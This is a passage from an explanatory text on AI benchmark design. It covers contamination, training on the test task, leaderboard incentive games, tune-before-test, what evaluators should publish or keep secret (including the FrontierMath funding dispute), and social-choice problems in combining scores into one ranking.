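The lower bound shows only that bad cases exist, so Shirali and colleagues also ran simulations on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only examples that some model could classify correctly, so zero error was possible in principle. The error still levelled off above zero, and on CIFAR-10, runs that began badly tended to stay bad. They also cite experiments with human annotators in which collecting questions meant to make a model fail didn't necessarily produce better or more robust models.

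These results concern tests designed to target a model's failures. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind avoids that problem and limits both adaptive reuse and contamination. Recht and colleagues in effect did this with their new test sets, but ImageNet scores fell by the equivalent of about five years of progress.

A designer who refreshes a test should therefore run some older models on each new edition. Suppose last year's winning tutor scored 80% on last year's test and this year's winner scores 81% on the new one, which looks like 1 point of progress. If last year's winner scores 74% on the new test, the actual improvement is 7 points.

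## Correcting for training aimed at the test

Renewing the questions can stop developers from memorising them, but developers can still prepare for the kind of question they expect. This is training on the test task. It uses none of the benchmark's questions, so a developer can do it while guarding against contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 tasks for training agents that use a computer's command line with 3,251 test items from existing benchmarks, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and overlaps in meaning. A model trained on tasks that pass such a check has still practised the kind of work that Terminal-Bench, one of those benchmarks, tests.

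Buyers often want a model that has trained on the kind of task being tested, since a model used to tutor maths should have practised maths. But developers do different amounts of this training, which makes their models' scores hard to compare.

### How much progress was preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect on 56 base models, which have finished their initial training on text but have had no post-training. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report mixing instructions and question-answer material into initial training. For the same amount of computing, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

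The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance.

To check that preparation could produce such a lead, the researchers took only the older models and trained copies of them on the same data. The copies scored about 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. The lead disappeared once both the copies and the originals had further training.

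Another experiment makes contamination an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead under the usual scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Removing the listed options from MMLU shrank the newer models' lead there to less than a point. Their advantage therefore came mostly from being better at multiple choice rather than from greater knowledge.

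The adjustment also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 models at every level of training compute, and the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained few test-like tasks, did no better than guessing. After it, none of the three families was clearly better relative to its training compute. Newer models still had practical advantages. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but costs more to run because it is much bigger.

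Preparation also explains some "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent from small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. After the models had practised on 64,000 examples, the rise began with less than a twentieth of that computation, and scores grew much more steadily with scale. The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score instead of all-or-nothing scoring, which some researchers had blamed for such jumps. Many smaller models apparently needed practice with the task before their scores could reflect what they knew.

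### The leaderboard game

Chen and colleagues model a leaderboard as a game in which developers choose how much to prepare. Each model has a fixed latent quality θ, which developers know but the designer doesn't. A developer spends effort e preparing for the benchmark, and the model scores v(θ, e). The developer's payoff is the reward for the model's rank minus the cost of the effort, c(e).

Chen and colleagues assume that a better model scores higher after equal preparation, that extra preparation helps less and less, and that its cost rises at least in proportion to the amount. They also assume that it gets no easier for a weaker model to close the gap at higher scores.

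Under these assumptions, any equilibrium in which developers choose definite amounts of effort must rank the models correctly. Suppose South had the weaker model but came first. First place would have to be worth at least the extra effort South makes to keep its score above North's. Because North's model is better, North could overtake South with no more extra effort than that. Taking first place would then be worthwhile for North too, so the situation wasn't an equilibrium.

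In fact, the only possible equilibrium of this kind is one where nobody prepares. The developer in last place gets the same reward whatever it spends, so it spends nothing. The developer just above can then keep its place for free, and the same reasoning continues up to the top. But this equilibrium exists only if no developer would gain by overtaking the one directly above it:

cost of overtaking ≥ reward for the higher rank − reward for the current rank.

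If the condition fails anywhere on the leaderboard, no such equilibrium exists.

Suppose North's tutor would score 78% without preparation and South's 76%. Each point gained by drilling costs £100,000, the contract is worth £1 million, scores are whole numbers, and the authority chooses North if the scores tie. The table shows, step by step, each company's best response to the other.

| Move | North's score and spending | South's score and spending | Winner |
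|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78%, nothing | 76%, nothing | North |
| South overtakes | 78%, nothing | 79%, £300,000 | South |
| North draws level | 79%, £100,000 | 79%, £300,000 | North |
| South overtakes | 79%, £100,000 | 80%, £400,000 | South |
| Several moves later | 85%, £700,000 | 85%, £900,000 | North |
| South gives up | 85%, £700,000 | 76%, nothing | North |
| North stops drilling | 78%, nothing | 76%, nothing | North |

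South gives up because another point would bring its spending to £1 million, the full value of the contract. North then has no reason to keep spending, and once it stops, South can overtake again for £300,000. In the earlier contest, both companies could settle on drilling, but each had only one month of work to allocate, and there is no such limit here.

If the contract were worth only £250,000 more than second place, South would never start. The incentive to start therefore depends on how the gap between neighbouring rewards compares with the cost of overtaking. A leaderboard that rewards only the winner has one large gap at the top, and one that rewards the top ten equally has a large gap between tenth and eleventh place. Rewards that decline smoothly can keep every gap small. Overtaking costs least when scores are close together, as they are on easy tests that most models pass and very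 hard tests that most models fail.

The paper's abstract says that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, but its proofs don't cover developers who choose their effort at random. In the example, if companies can spend any amount and scores aren't rounded, there is an equilibrium in which each company spends nothing a fifth of the time and otherwise aims for a random score between 78% and 86%, with every score equally likely. South, which has the worse model, then wins 48% of the time, and the companies together spend an average of £800,000 on drilling. The guarantee of a correct ranking doesn't extend to this case.

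### Tuning every model before the test

The designer usually can't control the rewards, because they come from customers and publicity, but can make it harder to overtake another model. Under tune-before-test, also called train-before-test, the designer gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring it. This training gives each model the easy gains, so further preparation achieves less.

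Suppose the authority tunes both tutors for the test until North's scores 90% and South's 88%, and each further point would cost £500,000. South would have to spend £1.5 million on the three points it needs to overtake North and win a £1 million contract, so it spends nothing, and neither does North. Chen and colleagues prove that more tuning by the authority never makes overtaking cheaper. Once there is enough tuning that no developer can profit by overtaking another, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which no one randomises, and in it nobody prepares further and the ranking is correct.

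They estimated how much training it would take to change the ranking of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using size as a stand-in for quality. They trained the models on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to each model's progress. Without prior tuning, 18 training steps would have been enough to change the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 more.

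A simplified version of their curve explains why the number grows so fast. Let a model's score, on a suitable scale, be α + β ln(1 + e), where α is its starting level, β is how fast it learns and e is the number of training steps. If the designer gives both models Δ steps, the weaker model catches up after δ more, where

1 + Δ + δ = K(1 + Δ)^(β of the stronger model ÷ β of the weaker model).

K is one more than the number of steps needed to catch up without tuning. For the pair of models hardest to keep in order, the simplified curve gives about 14 steps without tuning, and the stronger model learned about three times as fast. Four steps of tuning would multiply K by about 5³ = 125, so catching up would take over 1,800 steps. If both models learned equally fast, catching up after the same tuning would take only about 70 steps.

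The protection therefore depends heavily on better models learning faster. The figure of 384,668 is also extrapolated to more than 100 times the longest training run in the experiment, so it is better evidence that overtaking becomes very hard than of exactly how hard.

Other evidence suggests that tuning makes rankings more useful. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks with and without tuning. They measured agreement between benchmarks by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time with tuning, up from 76% without it.

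The improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks, because the researchers excluded six on which tuning gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. But tuning doesn't seem to have created the agreement artificially, because how well base models predicted ordinary text before tuning was a good guide to their rank on the benchmarks afterwards.

### Where the assumptions could fail

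The game assumes that one number describes a model's quality on the benchmark. If North's tutor is better at algebra and South's at fractions, the correct ranking depends on how much the authority cares about each. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after tuning, up from 70% before tuning. However, their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and those trained with more computing tended to score higher on this factor. Such large differences in scale make a single ranking easier to find. Rival models of similar size might differ mainly in ways the factor doesn't capture.

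Developers may also have different costs. Chen and colleagues show that when one developer's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, the game is equivalent to one with equal costs and adjusted scores. But the adjusted scores may break the assumption that the better model scores higher for the same effort. Suppose that after tuning, each additional point costs South £100,000 and North £1.2 million, perhaps because South already owns suitable data. South can spend £300,000 to reach 91%, and North would lose money by matching it, so the equilibrium is stable even though the worse model wins.

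The game also assumes that the designer's tuning has the same effect as the developer's own preparation. A developer with better data or a better training method may keep an advantage that the designer's tuning can't remove. A developer could also build a model to respond especially well to the expected tuning, which would move the competition to a different stage. The game also leaves out chance, and chance reduces the reward for barely overtaking a competitor.

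The most immediate obstacle is that the designer has to be able to train the models, which some commercial providers don't make easy. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers and reply that the method would give them a reason to allow tuning. That reason is weak for a company whose model already sells well, and a leaderboard without the leading commercial models would be less useful to buyers.

Tuning also changes what the ranking means. The ranking of tuned models shows which would be best after adaptation, which helps a company choosing a base for its own product. A school authority that will use a tutor as sold also needs the untuned scores.

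### Tuning without a training set

When a benchmark has no suitable training data, the choice of substitute data can greatly affect the result. Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel trained a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* presents their alternative, which requires only one question with a known answer.

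The model first practises on that question, with a reward for getting it right, until it has learned the format. It then answers each benchmark question many times, and the training program rewards answers that match the model's most common one, without using the answer key. To check that the model wasn't just adapting to particular questions, the researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well.

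They used the method to compare a maths model from the Qwen2.5 family with versions that other groups had trained further for reasoning. In published scores, those versions led by an average of 27 points. After the researchers applied the method to all the models, the lead almost disappeared. One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, had learned from a stronger model's answers and stayed ahead. The researchers conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

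That conclusion may go too far. Rewarding a model for its most common answer makes it more consistent, and some of the specialised models' original lead may have come from being more consistent. Pupils benefit from that consistency, even if the model can't solve any new kind of problem. The procedure also changes the model's parameters, so it doesn't solve the problem of access to commercial models.

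### When larger prizes help

In the leaderboard game, all effort goes into preparing for the benchmark, so larger gaps between rewards can only do harm. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, also let contestants improve their models. Creative effort, such as inventing a new method, raises the score and produces something useful beyond the contest. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of standard settings, raises only the score. More capable contestants get more from creative effort, but everyone gets the same from mechanistic effort.

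Each contestant knows its own ability but not its rivals', and luck affects the scores. Unlike the leaderboard game, this contest always has an equilibrium in which each contestant's ability fully determines its effort. Contestants also gain something from a good score even without a prize, such as a better reputation with employers. Qiu and colleagues therefore use contestants' behaviour without prizes as the baseline. A contestant is benchmark hacking if the contest makes it do more mechanistic work than in the baseline but no more creative work.

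In a simplified example, prizes raise the value of each extra point. Creative work yields 0.5, 1.5 or 3 points per unit for a weak, middling or strong contestant. Mechanistic work yields 4 points per unit at first, and one point less for each unit already done. The effort needed for another unit of either kind equals the total work done so far.

| Creative and mechanistic effort | No prize: a point is worth 1 | Small prizes: a point is worth 1.5 | Large prizes: a point is worth 3 |
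|---|---|---|---|
| Weak contestant | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2.4 | 0 and 3 |
| Middling contestant | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2.4 | 2 and 2.5 |
| Strong contestant | 2 and 1 | 3.5 and 1 | 8 and 1 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that larger prizes can reduce the number of contestants who hack. With small prizes, the weak and middling contestants both hack. With large prizes, the middling contestant runs short of profitable mechanistic work and starts to create, so only the weak one hacks, though it hacks more than it does with small prizes. The reduction occurs only once a contest exists, because nobody hacks in the baseline case without prizes.

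The "more skewed" prizes they recommend are ones where every gap between neighbouring prizes is at least as large as before. For example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are more skewed than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3. If last place already earns nothing, widening some gaps without narrowing any always raises the total prize money. The theorem therefore doesn't support moving money from second prize to first within a fixed budget, which would widen one gap and narrow another.

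Qiu and colleagues report that data from 26 competitions on Kaggle, the machine-learning platform, support their predictions. They couldn't observe effort directly, so they treated steadily rising scores as a sign of creative work and fluctuating scores as a sign of trial and error. The evidence is fairly weak, since patiently searching through standard settings can also produce steady gains.

The two theoretical models give opposite advice about prizes because they describe different stages of development. If the AI models are finished and the authority only wants to rank them, large prizes mainly encourage drilling, so the authority should keep the gaps between prizes small or tune the AI models before ranking them. If the authority wants someone to invent a better way of teaching fractions, a large prize can pay for the invention.

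The authority might also combine a prize with tuning. In the example, suppose the authority does 3 units of mechanistic work on every entry before scoring. Even with the small prizes, the middling contestant would then do 2.25 units of creative work instead of none, because creative work would raise its score faster than more mechanistic work. Neither paper tests this combination, and it would work only if the authority could do the mechanistic work about as well as the contestants.

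## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

The designer of an AI evaluation can decide separately whether to publish each of five things: the questions, the kinds of task, their weights in the total score, the code that marks the answers, and the results. An exam board makes a similar choice when it publishes its syllabus but keeps the questions secret until the day of the exam.

| Published item | What users gain | What critics gain | What developers gain |
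|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | They can see whether the test resembles their own needs | They can find wrong answer keys | They can memorise the answers |
| Kinds of task | They learn what the score covers | They can point out gaps | They can train for those kinds and neglect the rest |
| Weights | They can recalculate the ranking with their own priorities | They can see whether the weights favour a sponsor | They can move effort to whatever earns the most points |
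| Scoring code | They learn what counts as a right answer | They can find marking errors | They can fit answers to the marking software |
| Results for each question | They can look up the kind of task they care about | They can recalculate margins of error and spot odd patterns | They can work out what the hidden questions reward |

Designers can also disclose only part of the information. The Ladder, for example, withholds most scores. Or a designer can publish results under code numbers, so that critics can check the statistics without seeing the questions.

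Scoring errors are easy to miss because they look like results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) is the corrected version of a benchmark in which language models play strategic games. The researchers checked the models' raw responses and found that their software had recorded default moves as if the models had chosen them. They also found that they had scored one game against the wrong target, and that one finding came entirely from a zero their analysis code had filled in. They have published the transcripts of all 1,855 games so that others can look for errors the researchers missed.

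### Why a published list can't reward anything outside it

Publishing the kinds of task has a less obvious drawback. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a game between an evaluation designer and a model developer, neither of whom knows every task that matters. The designer can test some tasks and the developer knows about some, and the two sets may overlap only partly. Each task has a social importance, such as how often people need it. The designer wants the highest possible average score weighted by importance, including on tasks it has never thought of. The designer first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds the model that maximises its expected score, and the designer makes any random draw only after that.

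If the designer announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to care about other tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that any incomplete list can fail. In their proof, one model doesn't score highest on the listed tasks but is so good at an unlisted task that society would prefer it. The developer still submits the model that does best on the list. The theorem shows only that failure is possible, and a list can work well if skill at the listed tasks carries over to the others.

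Suppose four skills matter equally for the school authority's tutor: solving problems, explaining solutions, spotting misconceptions, and writing plainly enough for weak readers. The authority has tests for only the first two. North has 100 days of work to divide among the four skills. Spending d days on a skill produces a score of 10√d, so each extra day helps less than the one before.

| What North thinks the test may cover | Days on each of those skills | Average on the two tested skills | Average on all four skills |
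|---|---|---|---|
| The two tested skills, from a published list | 50 | 71 | 35 |
| Those two and one other | 33 | 58 | 43 |
| All four | 25 | 50 | 50 |

If the authority keeps its list secret and North thinks all four skills might be on it, pupils get a better tutor, even though the authority still can't test two of the skills. But the better tutor gets a lower measured score, 50 instead of 71.

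In Truong and colleagues' method, the designer draws one task at random from a secret collection and uses only the score on that task. The developer then trains for every task it thinks the designer might draw, and puts more effort into the likelier ones. The secrecy matters more than the draw. If North knew the whole collection, its expected score on one random task would equal its average over the collection, so it would go back to training for two skills. In a one-off test, the authority could mark North on the whole secret collection, which would give the same incentive and a steadier score. Drawing only a few tasks helps when the authority repeats the test, because developers learn which tasks each test used.

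The method can't help with a skill that neither side has thought of. It also works in this example only because North overestimates what the authority can test.

### How much wrong beliefs can cost

The result depends on how closely the developer's beliefs match social importance. Total variation distance, or TV, measures the mismatch. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probability the developer gives each task and that task's importance. TV is 0 when the two match exactly and 1 when they have nothing in common. Let B be the largest possible difference between two models' scores on the same task. Truong and colleagues prove that

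shortfall ≤ 4B × TV,

where the shortfall is how far the developer's model falls below the best achievable average.

The developer submits the model it expects to have the highest average score. That model can be worse than the ideal one only if the developer misjudges the average score of one or both models. In the proof, the error for each model can be as large as 2B × TV.

No shortfall can exceed B, so the bound is informative only when TV is below ¼. In the middle row of the table, TV is exactly ¼, because North gives three skills a probability of one third each, while all four have an importance of one quarter. Scores run from 0 to 100, so the bound is 100 points, but the actual shortfall is about 7. If North instead gave the four skills probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, TV would be 0.1, the bound would be 40 points and the actual shortfall would be about 1.

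Some of this slack comes from the proof. Comparing the two models' scores task by task gives a tighter bound of 2B × TV, which stays informative until TV reaches ½.

### What repeated tests reveal

A leaderboard that runs every week gradually shows developers what its designer likes to test. In Truong and colleagues' repeated game, the designer draws k tasks per round and everyone sees which they were. The developer starts with correct beliefs, held as firmly as if it had already seen |F| tasks, where |F| is the number of tasks that matter. After t rounds, a share kt/(kt + |F|) of its beliefs comes from the tasks it has seen. At worst, those tasks are a completely misleading guide to social importance, so TV is at most that share and

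shortfall ≤ 4B × kt/(kt + |F|).

With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, developers have seen 200 tasks after 10 rounds. The limit is then 4B × 200/1,200, or about 0.67B. From round 17 the limit exceeds B and so guarantees nothing, whereas the tighter bound would remain useful until round 50. In the long run, leaked tasks do harm only if the designer's collection of tasks is unrepresentative, because a developer that learns to predict a representative test has learned what matters.

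The designer can slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but this makes scores noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have variance σ² and the designer's collection contains N tasks, the variance of the average over k of them is

(σ²/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1).

The table takes a standard deviation of 20 points and a collection of 400 tasks, drawn from the 1,000 that matter.

| Tasks drawn per round | Standard error of the score | Limit on the shortfall after 10 rounds | Limit guarantees nothing from |
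|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 0.04B | round 334 |
| 5 | 8.9 points | 0.19B | round 67 |
| 20 | 4.4 points | 0.67B | round 17 |
| 100 | 1.7 points | none | round 4 |

Even if every tutor gets the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.7, the difference between two tutors' scores on a single task has a standard error of about 15 points. The developer's reward in the game is also the score itself, so noise doesn't change what a developer does on average. But if only first place earns a contract, luck would decide most contests based on a single task, which would weaken the incentive to improve at all.

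### Adding tasks that the test has missed

Truong and colleagues propose repeatedly adding kinds of task that the test has neglected, not just new questions of the old kinds. In their model, users run into failures and are more likely to complain about severe ones, so the designer tends to find the biggest gaps. In each round, the designer moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near a newly found gap, which multiplies the original bias by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.1, about 35% of that bias remains after 10 rounds and 10% after 22. Some error persists because each correction concentrates on one area.

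Real complaints are a less reliable guide, because a pupil who can't follow the tutor's written explanations may also be the least likely to write to the authority. Adding tasks is also slow. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, the large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

They also offer a formula for the number of tasks to draw, which minimises the sum of the score's variance and the limit on the long-run shortfall:

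k = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

For scores between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, 1,000 tasks and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives an optimum of about two tasks per round. The standard error would then be 14 percentage points, which few buyers would accept. The formula adds a squared quantity to an unsquared one, so its answer depends on the units. If the same scores and shortfall were expressed in percentage points, the optimum would be 25 tasks per round. A designer therefore has to decide separately how much noise users can tolerate.

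Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question draws on them. The simulated designer knew only 90 questions from a pool of 400, the ones that used four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among the eight skills.

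The developer's average over the whole pool stayed low when the designer published its tasks, no matter how many it published. With a secret draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best possible average. In games of 200 rounds without correction, the shortfall kept growing, and it grew faster when the designer revealed more tasks per round. With correction, the shortfall rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and correct slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

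The simulation tests the formulas more than it tests how developers behave. The researchers trained no new models, and the fixed budget assumes that more improvement in one skill always means less in another. Real training often improves several skills together, and a narrow published list would then do less harm.

### When hiding the weights helps

Economists have studied the related question of whether to hide the scoring weights when everybody knows the tasks. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes him and describes how American law schools responded to the published weights in the *U.S. News* ranking. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test score, and some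 created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

Ederer and colleagues model an agent that does two tasks, one of which is harder for it, and only the agent knows which. The employer wants both done, and offers a menu of contracts with published pay rates that pay in proportion to results. To get an agent to do its harder task, the employer has to offer a contract that pays more for that task. But an agent that finds the same task easy will also choose that contract, and will then do only that task. They prove that no such menu gets both types of agent to work on both tasks.

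Their alternative is to choose by coin toss which task earns the higher rate, and to reveal the result only after the agent has decided how much effort to put into each task. An agent that dislikes risk then works on both tasks to insure itself against either result.

Suppose the authority will pay North 2.2 per unit of whichever task the coin picks and nothing for the other. North's cost is ½(e₁ + 1.2e₂)², where e₁ is its effort on the easier task and e₂ its effort on the harder one. The number r measures how strongly North dislikes risk.

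| North's attitude to risk | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (r = 0) | 1.10 | 0 |
| Mild dislike (r = 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Strong dislike (r = 1) | 0.50 | 0.42 |

A published rate of 1.1 for each task would produce the efforts in the first row, so the coin toss achieves nothing if North is indifferent to risk. If North dislikes risk, it will want higher pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that published rates are better when the employer knows which task the agent finds easier, when the agent hardly minds risk, or when the employer has little need for balance. Hidden weights can be better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure results accurately.

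A large AI company with many products may care little about the risk in any single leaderboard, so uncertain weights alone may not make it balance its work across skills. A start-up that will fail without the contract is more likely to do so. In the earlier example, North divided its 100 days among several skills because each extra day on a skill helped less, not because it disliked risk.

The result also depends on considering only simple contracts that pay in proportion to results. Ederer and colleagues accept that a more complicated published contract could beat the coin toss, but they expect agents to find it hard to understand. For a leaderboard, the authority may have the simple option of announcing that only the lower of a tutor's two scores will count. This would encourage balance without secrecy, but it requires testing both skills, so the case for secrecy is strongest when the designer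 suspects that its tests leave something out.

### The costs of secrecy

Users of a secret test have to trust its designer. They can't check whether the answer key is right, whether a random draw was really random, or whether one company saw the questions in advance.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how errors can survive in a private test. Only 12 of its problems are public. In June 2026, 19 months after launching it, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Scores rose across the board but the ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors therefore mattered more to people who wanted to know how much mathematics AI could do than to people choosing between models. Outside mathematicians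 might have found the errors sooner if the problems had been public. But errors can also go unreported in public tests for a long time. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI announced that most of the tasks it had audited were faulty.

FrontierMath also led to a dispute over privileged access. At its launch in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, and the public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after a contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians hadn't known about the funding.

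According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly, but the contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

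Epoch acknowledged in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only a "verbal agreement". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout, according to The Decoder.

Even a developer that keeps such a promise can benefit from access. It can find out which kinds of problem its model fails, train for those, and test several versions privately before choosing which score to announce. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development, but outsiders could not verify this.

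A later test gives some reassurance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports results on 48 of the hardest problems. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of them, and Epoch withheld the other 20. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (11%) at least once. Memorised answers would produce the opposite pattern. If access made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the withheld set would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The test also used a different model, so it can't settle whether access helped o3.

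Epoch AI has since acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give AI companies equitable access. A newer part of *FrontierMath* consists of unsolved problems, and Epoch offers any company the programs that check solutions for a fee. This removes exclusive access, though large companies can pay the fee more easily.

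Unsolved problems also reduce the need for secrecy, because there are no answers to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Models have to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. Seventeen of the problems have now been solved, and Epoch AI links to the proofs and full transcripts of its own successful attempts where these are public. Published solutions can leak into later models' training data, so Epoch AI compares the date of each solution with the date each model's training data ends.

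This works for mathematics because a computer can check a proof far more easily than anyone can find one. No program can check in the same way whether a twelve-year-old will understand an explanation, so the school authority still needs some secret questions.

The authority can still tell developers what matters. The bound on the shortfall is small when developers' beliefs match social importance, so the authority can publish a syllabus that lists all four skills and their importance, and keep secret which ones each edition will test. It can also publish the marking code and let a few outside teachers inspect the questions in confidence. Before the test, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the question file. Once the authority releases the retired questions, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that it didn't change them after seeing the entries. The syllabus should include only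 skills that the authority intends to test at some point, because developers who noticed that a skill never came up would stop preparing for it.

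## Combining several tests into one ranking

After testing several skills, the school authority has several scores for each tutor but only one contract to award. Combining the scores is like counting votes in an election where each task is a voter and each tutor is a candidate. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many rankings into one, shows what any counting method can and can't achieve.

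Suppose three tutors take three tests.

| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | A | B | C |
| Explaining solutions | B | C | A |
| Spotting misconceptions | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No order can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so any published ranking will disagree with two of the three tests about at least one pair. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

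Such cycles also occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on accuracy, speed and length of output, treating each metric as a voter. On the formal logic questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The paper found such a cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

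Most comparisons don't produce a cycle. Across many combinations of metrics and mostly small sets of models, majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, against 67% for random rankings. The 94% is inflated because four of the six metrics were near-identical versions of accuracy. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure was 81%. Cycles are rarer than in random rankings partly because many trade-offs run along a single line, for example from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. If results on each metric peak at one point on the line and get worse in both directions, an odd number of metrics can't produce a cycle.

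### Arrow's conditions

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of counting rankings solves the problem in general. His theorem covers methods that use only the order of the models on each task. With three or more models, no such method can always produce a consistent overall ranking and meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of task rankings.
- If A beats B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
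- No single task always decides the order.
- The order of A and B depends only on how A and B compare on each task.

The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, matters most for leaderboards. It means adding a weak model should not change which of two stronger models ranks higher.

The cycle shows why the conditions conflict, at least for a method that treats all tests alike and all models alike. Under independence, how such a method ranks two models can depend only on how many tests each one wins. Every pair in the cycle splits two to one, so the method must treat all three pairs the same way, and the only consistent result is a three-way tie. The method must therefore count every two-to-one split as a tie. But suppose two tests rank the tutors A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B. C would tie with both A and B, so A and B would have to tie with each other, even though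 A beat B on all three tests.

### Averages, mean ranks and win rates

Suppose the authority now marks four skills out of 100, and a fourth tutor, D, enters late.

| Tutor | Solving | Explaining | Misconceptions | Plain writing | Average score | Mean rank before D enters | Mean rank after D enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 74 | 60 | 72 | 72 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 68 | 84 | 73.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
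| C | 76 | 60 | 50 | 66 | 63 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| D | 58 | 53 | 64 | 73 | 62 | | 3 |

B has the best average. Before D enters, A has the best mean rank. A and B tie in a direct comparison, since each wins on two skills.

D has the lowest average and scores below B on every skill, but adding it moves B ahead of A on mean rank. D ranks below B but above A on misconceptions and writing, which pushes A down a place on both. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. With m models and no ties, it equals (m − mean rank)/(m − 1), so it always gives the same order as mean rank. Adding D lowers A's win rate from 75% to 67% and raises B's from 62.5% to 75%.

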